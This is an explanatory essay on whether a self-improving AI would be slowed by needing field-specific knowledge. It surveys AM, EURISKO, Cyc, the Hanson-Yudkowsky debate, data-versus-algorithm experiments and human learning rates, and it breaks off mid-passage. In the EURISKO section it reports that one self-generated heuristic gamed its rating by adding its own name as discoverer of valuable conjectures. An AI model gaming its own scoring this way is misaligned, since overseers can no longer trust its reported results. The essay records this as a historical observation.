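# Whether a self-improving AI is limited by how fast it can learn new fields

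## The question and the ideas it rests on

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, which then make further improvements. Forecasts of its speed usually start from algorithms and computer chips. But an AI that becomes very good at designing AI does not automatically know medicine, tax law or metallurgy. If it has to learn such fields from material that arrives at a limited rate, that rate may determine the speed of much of the later progress.

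A company might have an AI system that does AI research better than any of its staff, and ask it to practise contract law and run a computer chip factory. The system has read many published contracts and most of the textbooks on semiconductor manufacturing, but it has never been in a negotiation where the client changed their mind, and it has never seen the factory's unpublished maintenance logs. It might take a week, a year or ten years to become competent, and the question is what determines how long.

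Current systems' abilities are uneven enough to make the case realistic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, but cannot take over editing Patel's videos. Yet in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. On that forecast, AI would have to master fields such as contract law and chip manufacturing between those two milestones.

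### Recursive self-improvement

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Turing guessed that this would take about as much work as educating a human child. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good noted that designing machines is one such activity, and concluded that the machine would design still better machines in an "intelligence explosion". Good's definition already includes mastery of every field, so Good did not have to explain how the machine would acquire it.

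Yampolskiy's definition is stricter than everyday use of the term, because it requires a recursively self-improving system to get better at improving itself. A program that buys more of the same kind of memory only runs faster, so it doesn't meet the definition, but one that engineers a faster kind of memory does. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) similarly requires each system in a series to help build the next, and the next to need less effort for an equally big advance or to get further on the same resources.

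No existing system does this alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and the company says it has not reached that point. It reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, while people were still better at choosing which problems to work on. Patel cites company figures showing that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

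Forecasters argue most about one version of the process, the software intelligence explosion, in which better software drives rapid, accelerating AI progress while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Because this could happen entirely inside data centres, the supply of knowledge from outside them matters.

### Fields and domain knowledge

A field, or domain, is a body of knowledge and skill that a person would study or train in separately, such as contract law or chip manufacturing. The boundaries are partly conventional. A lawyer who moves from leases to patent licences has some studying to do, though less than one who moves to chemistry. The concept is still useful because schools, professions and data suppliers all organise themselves by field.

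Domain knowledge is the facts, methods and judgment specific to one field. Some of it is in print, but some is tacit knowledge, which practitioners have not written down and often cannot. For example, an engineer may recognise that a machine is drifting out of adjustment well before being able to say which reading showed it.

Written records can also leave out how the work was done. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which analyses how a shortage of data could delay AI progress, gives the example of financial modelling. A company's training data may contain plenty of finished Excel models but no record of the steps an analyst takes to build one. To fill such gaps, AI companies pay for expert trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a skilled person doing a task. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes very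 specific job listings for this work, including ones for people who convert old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. It estimates that at least hundreds of human experts contribute to each skill.

### How a language model learns

Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks that developers train to predict how a text continues. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it does with its input. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they have random values when training begins.

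Pretraining comes first. The network reads text as a series of tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over a huge amount of text. Some of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, were trained on about 22 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning but is not yet much use as an assistant.

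In fine-tuning, developers continue training the base model on a smaller, more selective set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions training a general-purpose model further on a large collection of radiological images. For contract law, the set might contain several thousand drafts with senior lawyers' changes.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores instead of examples. It attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that a common method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. This can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally. If every attempt at a merger agreement fails, there is no success to reinforce, which is one reason developers buy expert trajectories before starting reinforcement learning.

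After these stages, the parameters stay frozen while people use the model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as current practice at the leading developers and adds that the later stages have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

A frozen model can still learn in another sense, called in-context learning, by using material placed in its input without any change to its parameters. For example, if a lawyer supplies a firm's style guide and ten of its past contracts, the model can draft an eleventh that fits. A new session starts without this material unless someone has saved it, or the model's own notes, in a file and supplies it again. Forethought thinks models already learn from far fewer examples this way than by training from scratch, though it also sees fairly large weaknesses in the current method.

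### The learning algorithm and the trained model

A learning algorithm is the procedure that takes in data and produces a network, called the trained model. People use "the AI" for both, and this causes a good part of the dispute about self-improvement.

The standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same algorithm, trained from scratch on Go, produces a network that plays Go at a superhuman level. Forethought gives other examples. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began as a tool for processing text, and engineers now also use it for images, sound and robot control. Yet a Transformer trained only to predict text cannot label a photograph. Similarly, a physicist cannot practice medicine without training, but the kind of brain that learns physics can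 also learn medicine.

So "AI generalises badly" may be a fair description of trained models and still be little evidence about learning algorithms. Conversely, a better algorithm doesn't come with knowledge of a field such as contract law. Somebody has to run it on contract law material first, and until then it is like Turing's child before its education. Genewein and colleagues divide self-improvement in much the same way. Changes to code and designs affect how capable a system could become given ideal data, while its actual capability also depends on the data it can draw on, which includes papers, proofs, software tools and notes from earlier work.

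In-context learning blurs the distinction a little. Pretraining gives a model the ability to learn from its input, so the trained model can itself act as a learning procedure.

### Sample efficiency and transfer

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It has two forms, which published comparisons between people and machines often mix.

Total sample efficiency counts all the data a learner needs from an untrained start. For language, Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while a leading model takes in tens or hundreds of trillions. Marginal sample efficiency counts only the data needed to add one more skill to an already trained learner, as when an experienced programmer picks up a new programming language. The same essay argues that AI does poorly here too, because a pretrained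 model in effect needs 100 different professors to learn the new language and a programmer does not. In principle, a learner might need a very large amount of data at first but little for each further skill, in which case only the marginal figure would matter for the company with the law firm and the factory.

Comparing how quickly people and AI systems learn to drive can mislead. A teenager learns in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles of data, but the teenager's hours leave out everything a young person already knows about objects, roads and other people. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats those hours as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pretraining. The researcher Steven Byrnes accepted the point in a reply but argued that a gap remains, since no algorithm available today could spend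 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

Sources also disagree somewhat about what to count as data. Forethought counts only what comes from the real world, so practice on synthetic data, which an AI system produces for itself, doesn't add to the total. Byrnes would include such practice when comparing machines with people, but not when the practical problem is a shortage of outside data. Both affect how long it takes to learn a field, but they draw on different resources. A company can produce more practice by adding chips, but that doesn't give it access to outside data such as a factory's unpublished logs.

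Transfer is the effect of having learned one thing on the speed or quality of learning another. It accounts for the difference between the marginal figure and the total one. *K2-Horizon*, for instance, reports getting a better coding model by starting from a version already trained on mathematics than by starting from the general-purpose one. Transfer can also be absent, or it can be harmful, as when a lawyer carries an assumption from one legal system into another where it is false.

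### What sets the time to learn a field

Five quantities fix the answer for the lawyer and the factory manager alike.

- How much the learner must learn. The contract law of one country is a smaller body of knowledge than that of fifty. Transfer from earlier fields reduces the amount still missing.
- How much it learns per unit of experience. A senior lawyer's correction, with reasons, teaches more than a bare pass or fail. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information however long the attempt was, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.
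- How fast experience arrives. Published text arrives as quickly as a computer can copy it. Records of work arrive only as quickly as people do the work and agree to share it, although many people can record at once: Forethought calculates that 1,000 workers in one job would supply about 300 years of experience in four months. Where a skill belongs to a single post, the AI would have to shadow the one person who holds it.
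- How much processing the experience takes. The system has to read the material, make practice attempts and adjust its parameters, all of which uses chips. Faster hardware and better software both shorten this part.
- How much waiting nobody can shorten. A chemical reaction runs at its own speed, a batch of chips needs weeks to pass through a factory, and a badly drafted clause may do no harm until the parties fall out years later. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI researchers that run at superhuman speed, which would still have to wait for the results of physical experiments and for the manufacture of better chips.

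The amount of experience a learner needs is the amount it must learn divided by how much each unit of experience teaches. Dividing that by the rate at which experience arrives gives the calendar time needed to collect it. The learner can process experience while more arrives, so often only the slower of the two matters. Waiting for results is harder to do in parallel. A thousand copies of the system can watch a thousand batches of chips at once, but if the settings for each batch depend on how the last one turned out, ten batches take ten times as long as one.

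Two rival answers to the opening question follow from different views of these quantities. According to the first, which Forethought defends, an AI that excels at AI research would design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples of a job than a person does. The company could then gather the data for contract law, chip manufacturing and most other work within months. According to the second, competence in each field depends on very large amounts of field-specific data, which practitioners and physical processes have to supply, so gathering it across the whole economy would take years or decades.

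## The argument that better algorithms are not enough

The forecast of years or decades rests on an argument that is older than language models. It has four premises.

1. Expert work in a field takes a large amount of knowledge specific to that field.
2. Little of that knowledge carries over from other fields.
3. Reasoning alone cannot produce most of it, so it has to come from people, records or experiments.
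4. The experience that carries it arrives at a limited rate, and no learning algorithm can manage with very little of that experience.

If all four premises are true, an AI that only improves its own algorithms will master new fields no faster than it gets experience in them. The argument fails if any one of the premises is false. For example, a system that could work out chip manufacturing from physics alone would not need the factory's logs.

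Researchers arrived at this argument in the 1980s, after trying to build programs that improved their own rules of discovery.

### AM and EURISKO

In 1976, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program for making discoveries in mathematics. It started with about 100 simple concepts and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next and which results to keep. A short piece of Lisp code defined each concept by testing whether an object was an example of it. AM altered and combined these pieces of code, looked for examples of the resulting concepts, and kept the results that its heuristics rated as interesting.

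Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructed how this took AM from sets to number theory. AM loosened its test for whether two lists were equal into a test for whether they had the same length. One heuristic then replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, which made lists of the same length identical. Lenat saw that these lists behaved like the whole numbers and named them "Numbers". AM next found that some factorisations, though not most, were pairs, and it made a separate concept of the numbers that factorise this way, which are the primes. Restricting addition to primes gave it the even numbers, and it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

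After that AM ran out of new results. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had uncovered. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* adds that the early success was partly luck. Useful mathematical concepts tend to have short definitions in Lisp, so a small change to one short definition often gave another useful concept. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and most changes to them gave nothing of value. Haase also found that AM used the heuristic that had produced the numbers just once, because the heuristic recognised only a few fixed patterns and its output had no structure left for it to work on.

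EURISKO was Lenat's attempt to make up for the missing heuristics. It stored heuristics in the same format as concepts, so one heuristic could examine and rewrite another. At first the results were terrible, because each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, some over a page long, and almost any change broke them. Lenat divided the blocks into many small labelled parts, which cut the average length from 60 lines to 3, and the program then began to produce valid new heuristics.

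EURISKO's best-known success was in a science-fiction war game. Players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than 100 pages of rules, and EURISKO's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat had typed in 146 concepts describing the game. The program simulated a battle, proposed several rules that might explain why the winning design was better, tested them in further battles and used the surviving rules to design the next fleet. Most competitors brought about 20 big ships with enormous guns, while EURISKO brought 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. The work took 1,300 hours of computer time, and every 12 hours or so Lenat went through the output, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%.

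The game suited EURISKO unusually well, because the rulebook contained everything there was to know and a simulated battle took at most half an hour. Most of the winning ideas were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. It did less well in other areas, finding no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and its changes to its own control code always caused bugs. One of its new heuristics reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture was found.

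In 1983 Lenat still thought the main lesson was that the program needed a language in which small changes to a rule usually made sense. Four years later, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) wrote instead that AM and EURISKO probably had enough methods but had started with too little knowledge. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the trees. EURISKO had run for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields, and a lack of computer time had not held it back. In their view, learning needs knowledge, as any other task does. A learner who knows very little cannot tell which new generalisation will be useful.

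This is a plausible diagnosis, but nobody had tested it properly. A good test would have run the same program twice, once with little starting knowledge and once with a lot. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that AI researchers had done no follow-up studies of why AM succeeded and failed. Lenat's own account also gives evidence for the other side, since EURISKO's biggest improvement came from a design change, the new format for its rules.

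### The knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum, Lenat's co-author, had come to a similar view through expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem such as diagnosing an illness. In their joint paper, they state this view as the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs a task at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can apply. They held that only a small part of this knowledge can be generalised across fields without losing most of its power, which is the second premise of the argument.

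Their best evidence was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For the formula C20H43N, the geometry of three-dimensional space alone allows 42,867,912 structures. The rules for how many bonds each atom can form reduce this to 14,715,814, and heuristics for reading a mass spectrum reduce it to 1,284,792. Basic chemistry removes about 210,000 more, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data then leave a single candidate. Matching this speed-up by blind search would take about 43 million processors.

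Lenat and Feigenbaum also described how performance rises with knowledge. A system needs some minimum knowledge just to state the problem. From there up to the level of an ordinary practitioner, each added piece improves performance more than the last. Beyond that level, extra knowledge mostly covers rare cases. They estimated that for many narrow tasks 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough for competence, and that about as many more bring a system most of the way to full expertise. With so few rules to acquire, a single narrow task might not take long to learn. The difficulty lies in the number of such tasks in a profession and in handling cases at their edges.

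Expert systems failed badly at those edges. In one of the paper's examples, a program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. According to the breadth hypothesis, people faced with an unfamiliar problem fall back on more general knowledge or borrow from what they know about a distant field. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less hard evidence for this than for the knowledge principle, so they called it a hypothesis.

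They went further and denied that intelligence needed some sophisticated reasoning method that had yet to be invented. The paper includes "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of vain hopes. They were too confident about this, since large neural networks did turn out to work, although they needed a huge amount of training text, which fits the knowledge principle rather well.

### Cyc and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

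To build an expert system, an engineer interviewed a specialist about how the job was done, wrote down the answers as rules, ran the program, and went back to the specialist with its mistakes. Specialists had never put most of their rules into words, and a wrong answer from the program often revealed a missing one. Feigenbaum called this slow step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Lenat set out to widen it with Cyc, a project that began in 1984 at MCC, a research company in Austin. Its staff would write down by hand the common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) explained why this should speed up later learning. People usually learn something new by finding something similar that they already know and noting the differences. With a large enough knowledge base, someone adding an entry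 could copy a close match and edit it, and eventually the program could propose entries itself. If it contained a military rule about infiltrators who undermine an enemy from within, and the fact that medicine resembles warfare in some respects, it could suggest that there should be a medical version of the rule.

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected three stages. People would first enter a broad base of knowledge by hand. The system would then know enough to learn faster by reading, and it would have to do its own research once it reached the limits of human knowledge. They estimated that the first stage would take under a million entries, two centuries of one person's work, $50 million and about ten years. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) reported that Cyc had half a million entries, with tenfold growth due by mid-1990 and another tenfold by the end of 1994. At about that point, which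 Lenat jokingly dated to September 1, 1994, it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own.

The change had not happened by that date. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported 100 person-years of work, which had produced about 100,000 general concepts and about a million handwritten statements about them. That is roughly 10,000 statements per person per year, or 40 per working day. Cyc had inferred millions more from these, and Lenat had earlier noticed that each new fact took less work to enter as the knowledge base grew. But by 2011 the economist Robin Hanson, an admirer of Cyc, conceded that it still did not learn fast.

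Language models reached Lenat's second stage without going through the first. They have no handwritten foundation and pick up much of the same common sense in pretraining. Lenat and Feigenbaum had ruled this out because they thought learning would not be an effective way to build the initial base. They were right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but the 40 statements a day turned out to be a limit on how fast people could enter it by hand. A better learning algorithm removed that limit for anything already in print. This counts against the fourth premise for written knowledge, but leaves open whether the premise holds for knowledge that nobody has written down.

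### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

In late 2008 Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of self-improving AI, in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. The two disagreed about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Much of their disagreement was about where ability comes from. Yudkowsky thought it came mainly from architecture, meaning the general design of a mind, while Hanson thought it came mainly from content, meaning accumulated facts, skills and methods, each of them particular.

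Hanson's opening example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team presented the computer mouse and working hypertext in 1968. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help the team build better tools. The team had most of the right ideas decades early, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became dramatically productive, even at making tools. Hanson argued that the team fell short because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

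*Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 summary on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, lists the arguments on each side. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans outcompeted chimpanzees, their close relatives, and that a chimpanzee cannot do science no matter what it is taught. This suggests that a fairly small change in brain design can make a vast difference. Hanson replied that the decisive human advantage was culture, because language let people pass on what they had learned. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough support for it, so a small difference could have had large effects without a great leap in design. Yudkowsky also noted that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as they would if some general feature of the brain mattered a lot. Hanson thought overall brain chemistry, or the tendency of similar people to marry, could explain this equally well.

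Hanson based his case for the importance of content partly on economic studies of innovation, which find that most of the value comes from many small improvements and that broadly useful ones are rare. He added that most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let people run old methods on a larger scale. He also cited EURISKO, which Yudkowsky admired as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving program yet built, and pointed out that its author had concluded that AI mainly lacked knowledge.

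The two sides were closer on domain knowledge than this suggests, because the fast scenario also requires the AI to acquire a huge amount of it. As Hanson described that scenario, the AI starts out knowing almost nothing and becomes so good at learning that within weeks it knows more than the rest of the world combined. The two sides differed on how much a better design can speed up this learning, which is the question the fourth premise raises.

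Later developments have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky had thought Lenat was wasting his time on Cyc. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias in 2008, expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents, and expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. One reader asked whether an AI might skip the curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia and the open web, which is more or less what language models did. But they needed far more computing power and human writing than Yudkowsky had expected.

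After language models had become useful, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano looked back and judged that Hanson had been right about the importance of human content, because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly did not create new knowledge. The claim about new knowledge has since weakened, as models now solve famous open problems in mathematics. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had been right about whether AI systems would trade what they had learned. Hanson had expected a lively exchange of content between systems, but developers mostly discard the old network and train a new one from scratch.

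Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go without any human games and beat every earlier version. It did not need the Go theory that people had developed over centuries. Hanson answered that narrow tools had always been able to progress without much content. Go, like EURISKO's war game, has complete rules, and a computer can play out the consequences of any move. In such fields the third premise is false, because practice inside the computer can replace outside knowledge. Contract negotiation is different because it has no complete set of rules.

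Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, offered a way to combine the two positions in *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Bostrom wrote the speed of an AI's improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. Bostrom considered recalcitrance separately for algorithms, content and hardware. Content can be easy to add even when algorithms are hard to improve, because people have already produced so much of it. An AI that reached a human level of understanding before reading the internet could quickly gain a great deal by reading it. Current models became capable by training on internet text, so they already have much of that gain, although a better algorithm might still get more out of the same text.

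### An experiment on data and models

These debates relied mostly on analogy and single cases. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) directly measured the contributions of algorithms and data to one part of AI development. For 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, which specifies details such as the network's design and how its parameters are adjusted, and a public dataset from the same period. They then trained models with different pairings, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10^19 arithmetic operations per model.

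Patel and Han compared the models on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The usual measure, how well a model predicts held-out text, would have been unfair because the models had learned from different kinds of text. They expressed each improvement as a reduction in the computation needed to reach the same score. The newer data, from 2025, gave a 12.0-fold reduction, and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold reduction. The two contributions were mostly independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the reductions multiply, the total is about 44-fold. Measured in doublings, data contributed 3.6 and recipes 1.9, or roughly two thirds and one third of the total.

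Training data changed a great deal over the period. The 2019 set, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate models to predict which pages would be most useful for training.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on algorithms hardly mattered. They think the main benefit of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible. Such runs can become unstable, run out of memory or become extremely slow, and much research went into preventing this. An experiment with small models can't measure that benefit, and the largest runs here used about one thirty-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-3 in 2020. Small models also gain unusually much from clean data because they have little capacity to waste,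 whereas a large model may do better with a bigger, messier collection. The benchmarks were also fairly easy, and the experiment did not cover reinforcement learning.

The gain also complicates the argument about domain knowledge, because it came from collecting and selecting pages that people had already put on the web. Nobody had to shadow a factory manager to obtain it, and software did most of the selection. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that automated researchers could test many such improvements themselves by training on different selections and comparing the results. Whether further gains will need experts from outside machine learning is a separate question. Patel and Han also point out that selecting from a fixed stock of text cannot continue indefinitely. They did not test whether synthetic data can extend that stock.

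### Which premises hold up

The premise that expert work takes a lot of specific knowledge is well supported. DENDRAL showed this for a single task. Language models became broadly useful only after training on trillions of tokens, which suggests the premise holds across many fields. Patel and Han's result is also consistent with it, although their benchmarks were very different from expert work.

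Whether reasoning can supply this knowledge depends on the field. The claim that it cannot is false for Go and for war games with complete rulebooks, and weak for much of mathematics, where a computer can check each step. It looks strong in the cases of the client who changes their mind and the factory with unpublished logs.

Two premises remain open. Lenat and Feigenbaum asserted that little knowledge carries over between fields, but their evidence came from handwritten rules, which may transfer much worse than what a network learns. The other premise is that experience arrives slowly and no algorithm can manage with little of it. That premise already failed once, when pretraining replaced the people who typed knowledge into Cyc by hand. It could fail again if someone finds an algorithm that learns a profession from as few examples as a person needs, a number that depends on how quickly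 people learn a new field.

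## How fast people learn a new field

Researchers have measured human learning in bits per second, attempts per skill, hours of practice and the age at which inventors get a first patent. People store new information very slowly, yet a student can master a small skill in about seven attempts, and a profession can still take ten years. For an AI that has to learn contract law or chip manufacturing, it matters how much of those ten years goes into learning and how much into sleeping, getting tired and starting from nothing.

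### Information stored and information used

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated in bits how much an adult remembers, partly from how fast people add to long-term memory and how fast they forget. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments behind the estimate. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took a test, often multiple choice, so that even a vague memory counted. Other people took the same test without having seen or heard the material, to show how many answers people could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the two groups' scores into bits and divided by the time spent on the material.

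Landauer found that people remembered close to 2 bits per second, whatever the kind of material. Over a lifetime that comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thinks the estimate is good to within a factor of ten, and notes that it excludes physical skills such as riding a bicycle. The total is tiny compared with the brain's 10^13 to 10^15 synapses, each of which might hold a few bits. Landauer speculated that people can recall facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than it needs to store them.

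Ordinary people retained two bits per second, but trained people can exceed that rate for a while. *One Minute Every Moment*, a forum post on working memory, gives the example of the memory champion Andrea Muzii, who memorised a 630-digit number in five minutes. That is about 2,000 bits, or 7 bits per second.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) addressed a different question, how fast people can act on information. They ran no new experiments. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they reviewed about a century of published studies and repeatedly arrived at roughly 10 bits per second. A typist at 120 words per minute produces 10 bits per second, and a narrator at a comfortable 160 words per minute produces 13. To separate perception from movement, they considered people who study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded.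 A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and a competitor who identifies it in six seconds takes in 11 bits per second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that this rate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The rate also depends on the method of counting. *One Minute Every Moment* puts human speech at about 39 bits per second, three times the figure for the narrator. Part of the gap is probably because people talk faster in conversation, and part is because a word carries fewer bits if the calculation allows for how well earlier words predict it.

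Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated the size of one body of knowledge, an adult's native language. For each part of the language they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning:

information learned = uncertainty before learning − uncertainty after learning

They assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms. If each meaning is a position along 300 dimensions, and each dimension takes one bit, the meanings take 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits. To test how well people know which words are common, they had 251 people choose the more frequent word in a series of pairs. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, about what they would score if they sorted words into four levels of frequency. That takes two bits per word, or 80,000 in all. They also counted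 the ways each of 111 textbook sentences could be divided into phrases, and calculated from this that grammar takes only about 700 bits.

The total is 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. It leaves out tone of voice and the conventions of conversation, among other things, and the figure for meanings depends on a very simple model of meaning.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
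|---|---|---|
| Landauer | New information still in memory minutes to days later | About 2 bits per second |
| Zheng and Meister | Information that changes the outcome of what a person is doing | About 10 bits per second |
| Mollica and Piantadosi | Knowledge of a native language at age 18 | 12.5 million bits, or 1,900 per day |

These figures are compatible. A typist can copy a page at 10 bits per second and remember little of it. At Landauer's rate, a person adds about 115,000 bits to memory in 16 waking hours. A child's 1,900 bits of language a day would be less than 2% of that, and the child also remembers faces, places and events.

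### Ten years of training in bits

The same rates give a rough idea of how much a person stores while learning a profession. Someone who trains 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for ten years spends 20,000 hours training, or 72 million seconds.

72 million seconds × 2 bits per second = 144 million bits = 18 megabytes

That is nearly twelve times the estimate for a native language. For comparison, suppose the profession's training covers 50 large textbooks of 400,000 words each. At the 5 bits per word implied by the typing figure, each book holds about 2 million bits and all 50 hold about 100 million. A field's textbooks therefore hold about as much information as ten years of memories.

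But they would not have the same contents. At 240 words per minute, a person reads 20 bits per second and, at Landauer's rate, remembers 2 of them, so one reading of a textbook leaves about a tenth of it in memory. Reading all 50 books takes about 1,400 hours, or 7% of the training, and leaves 10 million bits in memory. The other 134 million would come from lectures, cases, colleagues and the work itself.

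The 18-megabyte estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Landauer tested people minutes or days after they learned something, and people forget a lot in ten years. Much of what they remember will also be useless for the job, such as what a colleague was wearing. Still, the total is small enough that a computer could copy it in about a second. Experts need years because they have to extract it from a much larger stream of experience.

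### Chess patterns and hours of practice

Studies of chess give some idea of what experts store in memory. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a strong amateur about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master did no better than the beginner.

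Chase and Simon concluded that strong chess players see familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as a single item, which they called a chunk. So masters do not simply have better memories. Simon's estimates of how many chunks a master knows ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 and centred on about 50,000. Learning 50,000 chunks in ten years means learning about 14 a day. That total is also far more than the 50 to 1,000 rules that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought would make a program competent at a narrow task.

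Simon and Chase also observed that hardly anyone had become a grandmaster with less than about ten years of intense involvement in the game. Other researchers found similar periods in fields such as musical composition, and the pattern became known as the ten-year rule. Magnus Carlsen is a clear exception, having taken up chess seriously at about eight and become a grandmaster at 13. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli studied Argentine players and found that one reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice, while another needed more than 23,000.

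The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that the kind of practice matters more than the number of years spent practising. He defined deliberate practice as work on a specific weakness, usually set by a teacher, with immediate feedback and many repetitions. In 1993 Ericsson and two colleagues asked violinists at a Berlin academy how much they had practised alone since childhood. By age 18 the best students had averaged about 7,400 hours, good students 5,300 and future music teachers 3,400. Even the best could rarely keep up more than about four hours a day.

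In 2014 Brooke Macnamara and colleagues combined 88 studies of practice and performance. Differences in deliberate practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences in performance in games, about a fifth in music and sport, around 4% in education and 1% or less in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of the studies had counted practice that was not deliberate. The figure for professions may also be low partly because job performance is hard to measure.

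These percentages measure how much of the difference between people is explained by practice, not how much practice a skill takes. If every surgeon trained for 15,000 hours, hours of training would explain none of the differences between surgeons, even though nobody could do the operations without training. For an AI, the important quantity is how much practice a skill takes, which the meta-analysis does not measure.

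### How much people learn per attempt

Teaching software records every answer a student gives, which is more reliable than memories of childhood practice. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) analysed more than a million such records from 27 datasets in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. The courses ran from elementary school to college and covered maths, science and language, according to Carnegie Mellon's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*.

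They divided each course into small skills and fitted a model that gives every student a starting level and a learning rate:

log odds of a correct answer = student's starting level + ease of the skill + (student's rate + skill's rate) × number of earlier attempts

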